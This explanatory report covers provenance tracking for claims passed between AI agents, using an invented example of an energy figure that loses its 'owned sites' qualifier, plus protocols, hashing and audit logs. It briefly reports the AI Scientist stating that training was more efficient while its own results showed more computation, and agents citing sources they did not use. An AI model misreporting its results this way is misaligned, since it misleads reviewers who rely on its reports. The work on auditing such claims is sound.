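# Tracing the sources of claims that AI agents pass to one another

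## How a claim travels through a system of AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps, calls tools and uses the results. Agents often work in groups, where one agent's conclusion becomes another's premise. A claim here is a single statement that can be true or false and that someone can check separately from the text around it. Its provenance is its history, from its original source through every step by which it reached the agent that now has it. That sequence of sources and steps is called its provenance chain.

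The subject draws on research into citation, information retrieval and computer security, which use different terms for the same things. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the same retrieved passage is called "evidence", "context" or "taint source" depending on the researcher's field. Their survey covers 71 works, 24 of them from 2026 and 17 of them unrefereed preprints, and they found no benchmark that tests a complete chain from source to final answer. They may have missed such a benchmark, because they collected the works by following citations outward from fifteen starting points and had no independent second coder.

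### Agents, tools and the context window

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To look something up, it needs a tool, which is a function that a developer has described to the model by name, purpose and arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives the example of a weather lookup. The developer's program sends the model a question about the weather in Paris and a description of a weather tool. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured request that names the tool and gives "Paris" as its argument. The program runs the lookup, gets back a temperature of 25C, and sends the model that result along with the whole exchange so far. The model then writes that the weather in Paris today is 25C.

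The runtime is the ordinary software between the model and the weather service. It executes the tool calls and assembles the text that the model receives at each step. The model receives only the tool result, which is whatever the runtime put into its input, and never contacts the weather service directly. OpenAI leaves the format of that result to the developer. Each result should carry the identifier of the call it answers, so at this point the runtime has an exact link between the request and the data that came back. The finished sentence about Paris has no such link and doesn't include the tool's name or the time of the lookup.

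An agent repeats this cycle. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a version in which the model requests tools and the runtime feeds back the results until the model replies without a tool call. This takes a turn or two for a quick question and can take dozens of calls for a complex task.

During a session, the model can draw only on its training and its context window, which holds the instructions, the tool definitions, the conversation so far, and the inputs and outputs of every tool. The window has limited space, so when it is nearly full, Anthropic's runtime replaces the older messages with a summary. The company warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. The summary can presumably also drop a qualifier from an early tool result, in which case a claim can change inside a single agent before any other agent receives it. Developers can have the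 runtime archive the full transcript before summarizing it.

Stored memory is text that the runtime keeps outside the context window, in a file or a database, and loads later, sometimes in a different session. An entry contains only the source information its writer included, which is often none.

### Lead agents and sub-agents

When a task is too large for one context window, a lead agent can split it among sub-agents, each of which works in its own window and reports back. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes such a system in unusual detail. The lead agent drafts a plan and saves it to memory, because the runtime truncates any context beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). It then starts several sub-agents, which search in parallel and condense what they find. On the company's internal test, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with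 Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%, but multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats. These are Anthropic's own figures for mid-2025 models, but the performance gain explains why developers accept the extra hand-overs.

Agents are designed to pass very little text to one another. According to Anthropic's developer documentation for its agent toolkit, a sub-agent normally starts with a fresh context window, and the lead agent passes it only a single string of text. The exception is a "fork", a sub-agent that copies the conversation so far. A sub-agent may read dozens of files, but only its final message enters the lead agent's window. The lead agent may then summarise that message in its own reply, so a developer who wants to preserve the wording has to instruct the lead agent to keep it.

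The compression that makes sub-agents useful also strips a claim of its source. The runtime saves each sub-agent's full transcript in a separate file, but the lead agent works without it.

### What MCP and A2A standardise

Developers used to write a custom connection for each tool and each partner system. Two open protocols, both now under the Agentic AI Foundation, replace much of that work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one independent agent delegate work to another. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant manager agent that uses MCP to read the restaurant's own inventory system and A2A to ask a supplier's agent for a price and a delivery date.

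An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and the host is the application that runs the model and talks to the servers. The July 2026 specification sets the format of requests and answers. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a result may contain text, images, audio, links to files or structured data. Optional annotations can give the intended audience, a priority and the time of last modification. A server can include a link to the underlying resource but doesn't have to. The specification's weather example returns 72°F for New York without naming a weather station or data provider.

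The server also cannot track how agents use its data. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) keeps the full conversation history with the host because a server should not be able to read what a user has told other services. As a result, the protocol gives a database operator no way to notice that an agent misquoted a row. The Model Context Protocol overview limits the standard to the exchange of context and leaves the handling of that context open, so whether a source label survives inside the application also depends on the application.

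A2A covers a looser relationship. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 froze in March 2026. According to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, it comes down to four objects:

- an Agent Card, which describes what an agent can do and how to reach it;
- a Task, with an identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed";
- a Message, made of text, files, web addresses or structured data;
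- an Artifact, which is what the task produced.

The protocol treats the remote agent as opaque, so a client does not get access to its tools, memory, model or plan. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* already listed cooperation without access to internal state among its goals. A company that sells an agent's services has good reason to want this. The buyer receives a finished research task as an artifact marked "completed", which includes its sources only if the remote agent put them there.

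In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) proposes messages that carry their own evidence. Ghosh observes that both protocols specify how agents frame and transport a message but do not settle whether the receiver should believe it.

### An example: the company's energy use

In this invented example, a company publishes a web page with the line "14.2 GWh at owned sites in 2025". (A gigawatt-hour is a million kilowatt-hours.) The figure leaves out several warehouses that the company rents. A user asks a system of agents for a short profile of the company, including its electricity use. A search sub-agent finds the page, a lead agent summarises the findings, and a writing agent drafts the profile.

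| Hand-over | Text that arrives | What the receiver no longer has |
|---|---|---|
| Web page to search sub-agent | The text of the page, including "14.2 GWh at owned sites in 2025" | Little, if the tool extracted the page well |
| Search sub-agent to lead agent | "Electricity use in 2025: 14.2 GWh (owned sites), from the company's website." | The page |
| Lead agent to writing agent | "Electricity use, 2025: 14.2 GWh." | The qualifier, and any mention of a source |
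| Writing agent to user | "The company used 14.2 GWh of electricity in 2025." | Any sign that three agents handled the figure |

When the search sub-agent fetches the page, the figure arrives in its original context, and the runtime has the page's address. The figure's source is best documented at this step. The sub-agent's message to the lead agent is already a paraphrase. It is a good one that keeps the qualifier in brackets and mentions the website, but the lead agent could check that the figure came from there only by fetching the page again.

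The qualifier is lost when the lead agent writes the brief for the writing agent. The lead agent has to fit findings from several sub-agents into a few lines, and the words in brackets look expendable. The claim still reads as a complete sentence without them, so the writing agent has no reason to look for a missing qualifier. Had the lead agent added "about average for the sector" from its training data, that remark would have appeared beside the figure in the same plain prose, with no note of which agent contributed each part.

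The writing agent then follows the brief accurately, so a reviewer who compared its sentence with the brief would find no fault. Someone could detect the error only by comparing the sentence with the source page, which neither the writing agent nor the user has in front of them. This kind of loss is familiar from human organisations, and researchers have begun to measure it in chains of agents.

Adding a citation at the end may not fix the claim. In Anthropic's 2025 research system, a separate agent goes through the finished report and the collected documents to find where citations belong. In the example of the invented profile, such an agent could well find the company's page, match the number and attach a link. The claim would then look better supported but still be too strong.

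### Where a claim can start

The figure in the example came from a web page. It could have entered the system in other ways, and the final sentence would have read the same.

A tool result is what the runtime returns after a call, such as a database row, a sensor reading or the output of a calculation. A document is a text that someone wrote for readers, such as a report, a contract or a web page. The two overlap, because agents fetch many documents through tools. With a database row, one asks whether the call happened and what it returned, and with a document one also asks who wrote it and on what basis. Documents can also enter without a call, as when a user uploads a file or a runtime loads a project's notes at the start of every session. As far as the receiver can tell, another agent is also an origin, although that agent's claim must have an earlier origin. The last origin is the model's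 training, which enables the model to produce plausible figures about a company without looking anything up. Stored memory is not a separate origin, because it preserves a claim that came from one of these places, usually at an earlier date.

A correct final answer does not show how the agents arrived at it. Suppose the company had no rented warehouses after all. Then "The company used 14.2 GWh of electricity in 2025" would be true whether the writing agent copied it from the page, took it from another agent's memory file or guessed it from an older figure. A user who checks the number learns that it is right, but not whether it came from careful reading or a lucky guess, and so not whether the next answer will be right too.

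Even a full log of the run would not settle everything. Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced an output from what supports it. A tool result can sway a decision without justifying it, and a false memory entry can cause an action without supporting anything. If a memory entry reading "about 14 GWh" had led the search sub-agent to prefer this page over another, the entry would be part of the claim's history but not evidence for the claim.

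### Hashes, signatures and shared secrets

Systems that make such histories checkable rely on a few standard tools from cryptography. The simplest is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Anyone who runs the SHA-256 function on the same copy of the company's page gets the same string of 64 characters. Deleting "at owned sites" from the page changes the string completely. Nobody has found a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so an agent that records the hash of a page can later show that a given copy is the one it read. Someone must have kept that copy, however, because nobody can reconstruct the page from its hash. Two programs can also get different hashes for the same data if they write the fields in a different order, so Ghosh's protocol converts every record to one fixed form before hashing it.

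A digital signature ties data to a particular party, which a hash can't do because anyone can compute one. The signer has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may have. Software uses the private key and the data to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. A2A supports signatures on Agent Cards, which are published descriptions of agents. Jones and Blount explain that a client can use the signature to verify that nobody has altered the card.

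Ghosh stresses that a valid signature identifies the sender. It does not make the content true, and in a conversation between agents, the sender is the one whose word is in doubt. If the writing agent signed its sentence about the 14.2 GWh, the user would know for certain which agent had left out the rented warehouses. A signature helps more when it comes from another party, such as a service outside the agent's control that records what a tool returned.

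The shared-secret signature, or HMAC (hash-based message authentication code), uses one key that both sides hold. The sender's software runs the message and the key through a hash function and attaches the result to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. A match shows that the message came from someone with the key and that nobody without the key has changed it. HMACs are fast to calculate and simple to set up. But the receiver could have produced the same code, so an outsider who trusts neither side cannot tell which of them wrote the message. An HMAC is therefore suitable for checking a runtime's own records for tampering, but a record meant to convince an outside auditor needs a digital signature.

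## What makes a chain of sources verifiable

A reader who doubts the sentence about the 14.2 GWh needs more than a link to the company's page. A provenance chain is verifiable if someone other than the party making the claim can follow it from the claim back to its origin and check every step. Five conditions have to hold:

1. No link is missing.
2. Every source is fixed, so that the checker reads what the agent read.
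3. The record does not rest on the word of the party making the claim.
4. The content of each link supports the next.
5. The chain ends in something that does not depend on the claim.

Each condition draws on recent work about AI agents, but the combination is this report's own. That work was done for different purposes, from auditing machine-written research to producing records for financial regulators.

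### The energy-use example under each condition

Raja (2026), in *Grading the Narrators*, takes the demand for a complete chain from the study of hadith, the reports about the Prophet Muhammad. Muslim scholars expected each report to come with a list of everyone who had passed it on, and a gap in the list lowered the report's standing however plausible its content was. Raja asks that each claim in an AI system likewise carry the full sequence of sources, agents and model versions that handled it, with timestamps. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, turn this into a measure called provenance coverage, the share of claims with a complete path back to their sources. The energy-use sentence would not count towards this share, because it leads back to the lead agent's brief, which names no source. The runtime's saved transcripts might fill the gap, but someone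 would have to match the figure across several files.

The company will probably replace its 2025 figure next year. A checker who then follows the address will find a different number and may conclude that the agent misread the page. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026), a protocol for attaching checkable records to agents' claims, guards against this by recording a hash of the source at the moment of retrieval. A verifier who fetches the page again must reject the citation if the new hash differs. This rule is strict, since even a new banner on the page would change the hash and cause the citation to be rejected when the figure was still the same. In practice, the agent's runtime also has to save a copy of the page.

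The survey by Wang and colleagues shows the need for an independent record, because in the systems they reviewed, whoever operates the agents could edit, shorten or reorder the log afterwards. That is acceptable for a developer fixing their own program, but not for an auditor. According to *VCT* (2026), which proposes tamper-evident records of conversations with language models, such conversations have already served as evidence in court even though they lack basic guarantees of authenticity. In the energy-use example, the lead agent has only the sub-agent's statement that the figure came "from the company's website". The runtime's log is better evidence because the model did not write it. But if the firm that runs the agents also sells the profile, the log is still the seller's own record.

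Support is the condition that the example clearly fails. Rasheed and colleagues measure it as provenance soundness, the share of citations in which the cited source entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the source is. A program scores each pair of source and claim from 0 to 1 and counts the pair if the score exceeds a threshold chosen for the field. If a citation agent attaches the company's page to the finished sentence and records the full path between them, coverage is one out of one, but soundness is zero out of one because a figure for owned sites does not entail a figure for the whole company.

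A record can also survive every hand-over without anyone asking this question. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) scores an agent's output on five checks:

- the output is in a valid format and contains a claim;
- the claim's support status matches the status that the agent received;
- the source is the same;
- the evidence is still there;
- the list of earlier steps is correct.

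These checks compare the agent's output with what it was given and do not reassess the evidence, so an agent that accurately passes on irrelevant evidence gets a perfect score.

A checker has to compare the final claim directly with the original source, as well as check each link, because support is not transitive, as Wang and colleagues note. For example, "14.2 GWh at owned sites" might become "14.2 GWh at its sites" and then "14.2 GWh in total", and a lenient checker could accept both steps.

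The condition on where a chain must end comes from *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* by Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), who hold that a claim is justified only if a chain of admissible inferences connects it to observations. They describe how a system that counts another model's opinion as an observation can end up justifying a claim in a circle. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) rules out such circles by forbidding loops among the records that justify one another. It also requires premises from outside the system to come from sources whose authority and scope are set in advance in the auditor's rules.

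The energy figure probably meets this condition. It presumably comes from meters or bills, which would show the same number if no agent had ever written a profile. It would fail if the employee who updated the web page had copied the number from an earlier AI-written profile of the company. The page would look the same either way, so the checker can't tell which happened by reading it.

### Derivation, support and influence

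Saying that a claim "comes from" a source can mean three different things. Wang and colleagues give a separate test for each, and any one of these relations can hold without the other two.

One text derives from another when an agent made it by transforming the other, for instance by copying, summarising or translating it. Suppose the search sub-agent has fetched two identical copies of the company's page and writes "The company used 14.2 GWh in total" from the first. The sentence derives from the first copy, but that copy does not support it, because the page covers only owned sites. The first copy also did not influence the outcome, because without it the sub-agent would have written the same sentence from the second.

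Support is a relation between two pieces of content, and a third party can judge it by reading only them. Suppose an audited energy report that no agent opened also gives 14.2 GWh for the owned sites. The report supports the sub-agent's message to the lead agent, even though the message did not derive from it. How much support is enough is a matter of convention. Wang and colleagues want annotators to set the threshold beforehand, because otherwise nobody can reproduce the annotators' judgements.

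An input influenced an agent's result if the result would have been different without it. Removing the input and running the agent again tests this. Suppose the sub-agent first tried to open the company's sustainability report, got an error message, and turned to the web page instead. If the report had loaded, the sub-agent would have taken a different figure from it. The error message therefore influenced the result, but no claim about electricity could derive from it or be supported by it, because it contains nothing about electricity.

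A log does not establish derivation or support. It can record influence when the runtime itself starts a step in response to an event, such as retrying a call after an error. For the texts an agent reads, the log shows only that the runtime supplied them, so an agent that received ten passages "used" all ten in that sense. According to Wang and colleagues, reporting such use as support is a common over-claim in citation evaluation. A log can also show that the lead agent wrote the brief without the qualifier, but it can't show whether this influenced the profile. The writing agent might have dropped the qualifier anyway, so the only way to find out whether a different brief would have led to a correct profile is to try one.

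### Where links come from and how well records are protected

A link in a chain can enter the record in three ways. The runtime logs recorded links as they happen (Wang and colleagues call them "instrumented"). A person or a model works out inferred links afterwards. Declared links are those that the agent itself states. Which of these is available depends on the relation:

| Relation | Recorded | Inferred | Declared |
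|---|---|---|---|
| The runtime gave a text to an agent | Yes, from the log | Not needed | Not needed |
| Derivation | No | By comparing the texts | The agent names the source of its summary |
| Support | No | A person or model judges the two contents | The agent attaches a citation |
| Influence | Only where the runtime itself starts a step in response to an event, such as an error | By running the agent again without the input | The agent describes its reasoning |

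Links that an agent declares are the weakest. An agent may cite a passage that it did not use, or act on a memory entry that it never mentions. A model's written reasoning is also text that it produced, so it can't serve as a log of what led the model to its answer. A citation is therefore the agent's assertion that support exists, and someone else still has to judge whether it does. An agent may cite a source that does not support the claim, or leave out one that does.

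A provenance chain usually mixes all three kinds. In the energy-use example, the runtime recorded that the sub-agent fetched the page, and the sub-agent declared that the figure came from it. Whoever compares the sub-agent's wording with the page infers that the page supports that wording. Wang and colleagues warn against giving such a mixture a single accuracy score, because the score would combine facts that anyone can reproduce from the log with judgements that careful annotators disagree on. Data models for provenance can store these differences with each link.

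The survey also distinguishes three levels of protection for the record. A logged record is just written down, and its holder can change it. A tamper-evident record reveals later changes, for instance because each entry includes a hash of the previous one. If the operator changes the sub-agent's message in such a log, every later hash stops matching. The operator could hide the change by recalculating those hashes, unless somebody else has kept a copy of the latest one. An attested record is signed by a party other than the agent whose claim it backs, such as the database service that returned the data.

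Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper-evidence, signing or attestation in the descriptions of the provenance and observability systems they compared. An attested record can still contain a model's wrong judgement that the page supports the company-wide figure. Stronger protection may also conflict with privacy, because the confidential tool results an operator withholds may be what the verifier needs. One compromise Wang and colleagues raise is to sign only the chain's structure, which may be enough to expose deleted or reordered steps without disclosing their content.

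### Verifiable, verified and true

A claim is verifiable if someone could check it, and verified once someone has checked it and it has passed. It is true if it describes the world correctly. None of these guarantees the next. Most verifiable claims in a long report will stay unchecked, because nobody has time to check them all.

In Kadaboina's protocol, a check returns one of three outcomes: verified, rejected or unverifiable. A "verified" claim is not necessarily true. For a medical claim, a verifier can confirm that a reported laboratory value matches the patient's record, but the protocol does not check whether the diagnosis is correct. For a claim that one case resembles another, the check can return "verified" just because the program calculated some similarity score. Kadaboina advises regulated users to refuse such results. A true claim can also be rejected because its source page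 has changed.

A false claim can have a sound chain of sources. Suppose a meter at one of the company's sites is miscalibrated, so the company reports 14.2 GWh for its owned sites when the true total is 15.1 GWh. The metering service signs its readings, the company adds them up correctly, and the agent saves the page, keeps the qualifier and cites the page. A checker will find nothing wrong with any link, even though the figure is false. The chain does support the narrower claim that the company reports 14.2 GWh.

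Conversely, the writing agent might add from its training data that the company was founded in 1987. If that is right, the profile contains a true claim with no chain. Raja's system accounts for both cases. It assesses a claim's chain separately from its correctness, because a trustworthy chain can still carry a false claim and being correct does not make up for an unreliable history. Grading the transmitters is part of that assessment.

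### Verifiable by whom

Whether a chain is verifiable also depends on who is checking. The operator of the agents can open every transcript, but a user who receives the finished profile usually can't. Access is harder still when the agents belong to different companies. *A2A-CaseVerify* (2026) describes a medical case in which a doctor's agent creates an order, a laboratory's agent produces a result and an insurer's agent receives the supporting documents. By the time of a dispute, the verifier may be unable to reach the agents, the servers or the original logs. In that case, a valid message from the laboratory's agent does not show that the evidence is complete, in the right order and about the right patient. *A2A-CaseVerify* proposes preserving linked evidence that a verifier can check offline.

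A signed record helps a checker only if the checker has reason to trust the key. The user of the energy profile might accept a signature from the metering service but ignore one from a key that the agents' operator created that morning, even though both signatures are mathematically valid. Kadaboina states that his protocol assumes an honest registry of sources, unbroken cryptography and verifiers that run uncompromised code. Someone who controls a web address can still publish invented data there. The protocol makes this observable but does not prevent it.

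The remaining limit is time and money. Rasheed and colleagues call a research agent auditable only if independent reviewers can check its claims with far less work than it took to generate them, using its outputs, its structured provenance and the cited sources. An agent fails this test if reviewers have to rerun the experiments or piece the reasoning together from logs. Their example is the AI Scientist, an automated research system that reported more efficient training although its own results showed 23% more computation and 18% more running time. The evidence was available to independent evaluators, but they found the contradiction only after hours in the code and logs, and few ordinary readers would have spent that long.

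Kadaboina's protocol handles the limit by setting a deadline, after which an unfinished check counts as "unverifiable", so a claim can get that label because the verifier was slow. A checker with more time or a different login might reach a different result from the same chain, so a report that calls a claim verifiable should specify which checker could verify it.

### Hearsay and chain of custody

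Raja cites a US rule on hearsay as a legal precedent for judging every link in a chain of sources. Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies. Rule 805, in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, exempts hearsay within hearsay from this exclusion if each part of the combined statement fits an exception. When a hospital record quotes a patient about an accident, for example, both the record and the patient's remark have to qualify.

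The comparison has limits because the exceptions concern whether a jury may hear a statement, and a statement that qualifies can still be false. The rules, in the text published by Indiana University, also define the maker of a statement as a person, which excludes a language model. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) treats machine-generated evidence under its proposed Rule 707 as a matter of reliability and authentication. A party might, for instance, explain how developers trained the system and show that validation studies found a low error rate.

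Chain of custody concerns objects, and the prosecution has to show that an exhibit is in substantially the same condition as at the time of the crime. In an opinion published by FindLaw, a federal appeals court presumes that police did not tamper with evidence in their custody unless something suggests otherwise, and gaps in the chain affect how much weight the exhibit gets. In *Constantino Torres v. The State of Texas*, published by Justia, a Texas court quotes the Supreme Court's explanation in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) that not everyone who handled the evidence has to testify.

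The conditions for agents are stricter than those in court in some respects. A hash check fails if anything has changed, whereas "substantially the same" leaves room for judgement. The operator of the agents also isn't given the presumption of honesty that the police enjoy, because the record must be independent. But courts deal sensibly with imperfect chains by giving the evidence less weight. A reader can do the same with the figure in the energy-use example if a transcript is missing, rather than treat it as worthless.

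### Whether a receiver should believe a report by default

The writing agent accepted "Electricity use, 2025: 14.2 GWh" without asking for reasons to believe it. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether accepting a claim this way is reasonable. They largely agree that people learn from testimony, meaning what others tell them. According to *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018), much of the debate is about how and when this happens.

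Reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* attributes this view to a worry about gullibility. Without such a requirement, a reader could justifiably believe any anonymous blogger whom they had no specific reason to doubt. Global reductionists require evidence that testimony in general is reliable, while local reductionists require evidence that the particular speaker is reliable on the occasion in question.

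The local version is more useful for an agent. A lead agent would accept a figure from a sub-agent only if, for example, earlier tests had shown that this sub-agent copies figures from web pages accurately. But the philosophical objections also apply to agents. C. A. J. Coady argued that trying to establish the general reliability of testimony ends in a circle or a regress, because one checks Alice's word by asking Bill, and Bill's by asking Carly. Developers face a similar problem when they use a second model to score the first. Another objection to global reductionism is that nobody has time to confirm enough reports for themselves. Similarly, a lead agent that reopened every page would lose most of the benefit of having sub-agents.

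Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer is entitled to believe what a speaker says unless the hearer has a "defeater", a reason to think that the statement is false or the speaker unreliable. Opponents object that this permits gullibility. But the view explains better than local reductionism how a traveller can reasonably follow a stranger's directions in a foreign city.

An agent that acts on any report in its context window is in effect following the non-reductionist rule. Reid defended the presumption behind this rule by appealing to human nature, arguing that people tend to tell the truth and have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. We cannot simply assume that either is true of a language model. The rule also works badly when summaries remove the warning signs it depends on. In the energy-use example, the words "owned sites" would have warned the writing agent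 against a company-wide total, but the lead agent had removed them.

Some philosophers combine the two views. In one hybrid, the speaker must actually be reliable, but the hearer needs only enough reason to make relying on the speaker not irrational. An agent following this view could accept routine figures on modest evidence about the sub-agent, and a developer could reserve full checks for claims where an error would have serious consequences.

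A verifiable chain is useful on either view. It gives a reductionist grounds other than the reporting agent's word, and it gives a non-reductionist a place to look for defeaters. Some reliance on testimony remains. If the chain ends at the company's web page, the writing agent can stop relying on the lead agent, but it still has to trust the company's figure of 14.2 GWh.

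## Recording where each claim came from

Checking a claim's history is much easier if every program that handled it described its part in the same terms. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a shared vocabulary for such descriptions years before today's agents existed. *PROV-DM* (2013) treats provenance as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing something, and its examples include web pages, paintings and cars.

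### The W3C PROV model

PROV has three types of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a printed book. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, a company or software. The firm that operates an AI agent is therefore also an agent in PROV's sense.

The links between nodes are named with past-tense verbs and point from a result back to what it came from. An activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, and one entity *was derived from* another. Other links show who was responsible. If a search sub-agent *acted on behalf of* a lead agent, the lead agent keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

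The energy-use example becomes a graph of nine nodes:

| Node | Type | Links back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The company's page, as it stood that day | Entity | Attributed to the company |
| 2. Fetching the page | Activity | Used 1; search sub-agent responsible |
| 3. The page's text in the tool result | Entity | Generated by 2; derived from 1 |
| 4. Reporting to the lead agent | Activity | Used 3; search sub-agent responsible |
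| 5. "Electricity use in 2025: 14.2 GWh (owned sites), from the company's website." | Entity | Generated by 4; derived from 3 |
| 6. Writing the brief | Activity | Used 5 and other sub-agents' reports; lead agent responsible |
| 7. "Electricity use, 2025: 14.2 GWh." | Entity | Generated by 6; derived from 5 |
| 8. Drafting the profile | Activity | Used 7; writing agent responsible |
| 9. "The company used 14.2 GWh of electricity in 2025." | Entity | Generated by 8; derived from 7 |

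A reviewer who starts at node 9 and compares each text with the one before it will find the qualifier in node 5 but not in node 7, which shows that the lead agent dropped it in step 6. The graph alone doesn't show the error, because node 7 does derive from node 5 and PROV has no link that means "supports". Wang and colleagues use nine relations to describe an agent's run, and the only two without any counterpart in PROV are support and contradiction. Both compare the content of two texts, whereas PROV records how things were made.

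An entity must have fixed aspects. W3C points out that a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge may therefore be two different entities. Likewise, the company's page today and its page after next year's update are two entities at one address, and node 1 has to be the earlier one.

Under the W3C standard, an activity's output does not necessarily derive from everything the activity used. If a painter mixes a paint that never reaches the canvas, the activity used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Likewise, the lead agent used reports from several sub-agents to write its brief, but the line about electricity derives from only one of those reports. The standard does not specify how to establish a derivation. A runtime can log the "used" and "generated" links in the table, but someone has to infer or declare the "derived from" links.

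### What PROV-AGENT adds

PROV has no specific terms for a prompt or a model call. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard with terms for both. In PROV-AGENT, an AI agent is a kind of PROV agent, and a tool execution is a kind of PROV activity. Each call to a language model is a separate activity that uses a particular prompt and model and generates a response. The record of the model includes its name, provider and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is.

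Developers add one line of code above a tool's function, and the team's open-source software, Flowcept, automatically records the function's inputs and outputs every time it runs. A wrapper around the language model records prompts and responses. If a tool relied on a model's answer, the software links the tool's run to that model call.

The use case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge. Sensors collect data on each printed layer, a physics model simulates the options for the next layer, and an agent running GPT-4o chooses among them. The agent also sees its previous choices, so one bad decision can affect every later layer. Souza and colleagues show how the graph would answer five questions, such as which prompt led to a surprising decision and where faulty data came from. In a preliminary evaluation, they ran the queries on a workflow that imitates the printing system, which was still under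 development. They give no figures for how complete or accurate the graphs are.

PROV-AGENT's main limitation for tracing claims is that it stores a whole response as one node. A sub-agent's report with twenty statements has a single set of links, which lead back to everything in the prompt. The graph would show which model call produced the energy figure, but not which passage the figure came from.

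### What an OpenTelemetry trace records and omits

Many developers already log their agents' activity with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. An OpenTelemetry trace consists of spans, each describing one operation with a start and an end. Spans can be nested, so a trace can show that the lead agent called the search sub-agent and how long the sub-agent took.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists the fields that a span for an agent should contain, including the agent's name and version, the model, the number of input and output tokens, and any error. Another field identifies the data source, but only as a whole database or website rather than a page or passage.

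The prompts and responses that agents exchange are "opt-in" fields, with a warning that they are likely to contain sensitive information, and the logging software may truncate them. If nobody has opted in, a trace of the energy-use example would show three agents, their models and their token counts, but no message text, so the words "owned sites" would not appear. Even when the full text is recorded, the conventions for agent spans have no field for a claim, its derivation or its support. Nested spans show which operation called which, but the reader has to work out whose words ended up in whose report.

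The format may still change. OpenTelemetry moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not made an official release from it by 21 August, according to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), a post on the software vendor TrueFoundry's site.

### Recording a claim step by step

Each claim needs its own identifier so that it can be traced. Some program must split the sub-agent's report into separate statements and assign an identifier to each one. The runtime is a safer source of identifiers than a model, which can miscopy a long one or make one up. Suppose the sub-agent's sentence about electricity becomes claim E1. The lead agent's shorter version is a different text, so it needs its own identifier, E2, and a link back to E1. If both versions were called E1, anyone who looked up the claim might find the wording with "(owned sites)" and assume that the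 writing agent had received it.

The runtime should save the source when the agent reads it. W3C gives the example of a daily weather report, whose provenance is hard to state with precision because the data behind it change from day to day. For a web page, both the file the server sent and the text the tool extracted from it are worth saving. If the tool failed to extract a table heading that contained "at owned sites", only comparing the two would reveal the mistake. The runtime should also store a hash, the address and the time of retrieval with the saved copies. For a database, the runtime can save the query and the rows it returned, since the database may later overwrite those rows.

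The record also needs the exact passage and its position in the snapshot, so that a checker doesn't have to search a long document. The passage must be long enough to include any qualifiers. A checker who saw only "14.2 GWh" could miss the error in the finished profile, which is clear from the full phrase, "14.2 GWh at owned sites in 2025".

The log should also record the model and the prompt. OpenTelemetry has one field for the model the developer requested and another for the model that answered, for instance "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613", because one name can cover several versions. If a version later turns out to misread tables, the developer can then find every claim it wrote. The log should contain the full prompt that the runtime assembled, because the developer's template would not show whether the model saw the qualifier. Even a complete log doesn't guarantee that a second run will give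 the same answer. OpenTelemetry also records the "seed", a number that fixes the random choices, but according to its documentation, reusing the seed only makes the same result more likely.

None of this helps the next agent if the identifiers stay in the log. A sub-agent can return its report as a list of claims, each with its identifier, and developers can require the lead agent to cite an identifier for every statement in its brief. The runtime can then reject identifiers that don't exist and flag statements without one. In the energy-use example, it would have flagged "about average for the sector" if the lead agent had added that remark from its training data.

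Entries in memory need a more detailed record, because an agent may read them months later. Wang and colleagues recommend storing the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote the entry, the supporting evidence, how the agent transformed it, a confidence level and the update history. They also recommend distinguishing raw observations from extracted facts, inferences and revisions. For example, "The page gives 14.2 GWh for owned sites" is an extracted fact, while "The company is a moderate energy user" is an inference and deserves less trust.

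Wang and colleagues consider how a developer with a fixed budget should build an agent that outsiders can audit. They advise logging each step rather than each token, and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and on people who judge support for claims under fixed rules. A finer log still cannot show what supports a claim or what would have happened without a given input. Detailed logs also take up storage and can expose private data. Identifiers for claims fit this advice well because they give the people judging support specific claims to judge.

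### Where identifiers get lost

Summarising is the most obvious way for claims to lose their sources. When the lead agent condenses five reports into a paragraph, one sentence may combine several claims. A sentence in the brief saying that the company "runs 12 sites and uses 14.2 GWh" needs the identifiers of both claims, but a model writing a short summary may leave them out. If the model keeps every identifier, then after several rounds of summarising a single sentence may list thirty sources, most of which contributed almost nothing to it.

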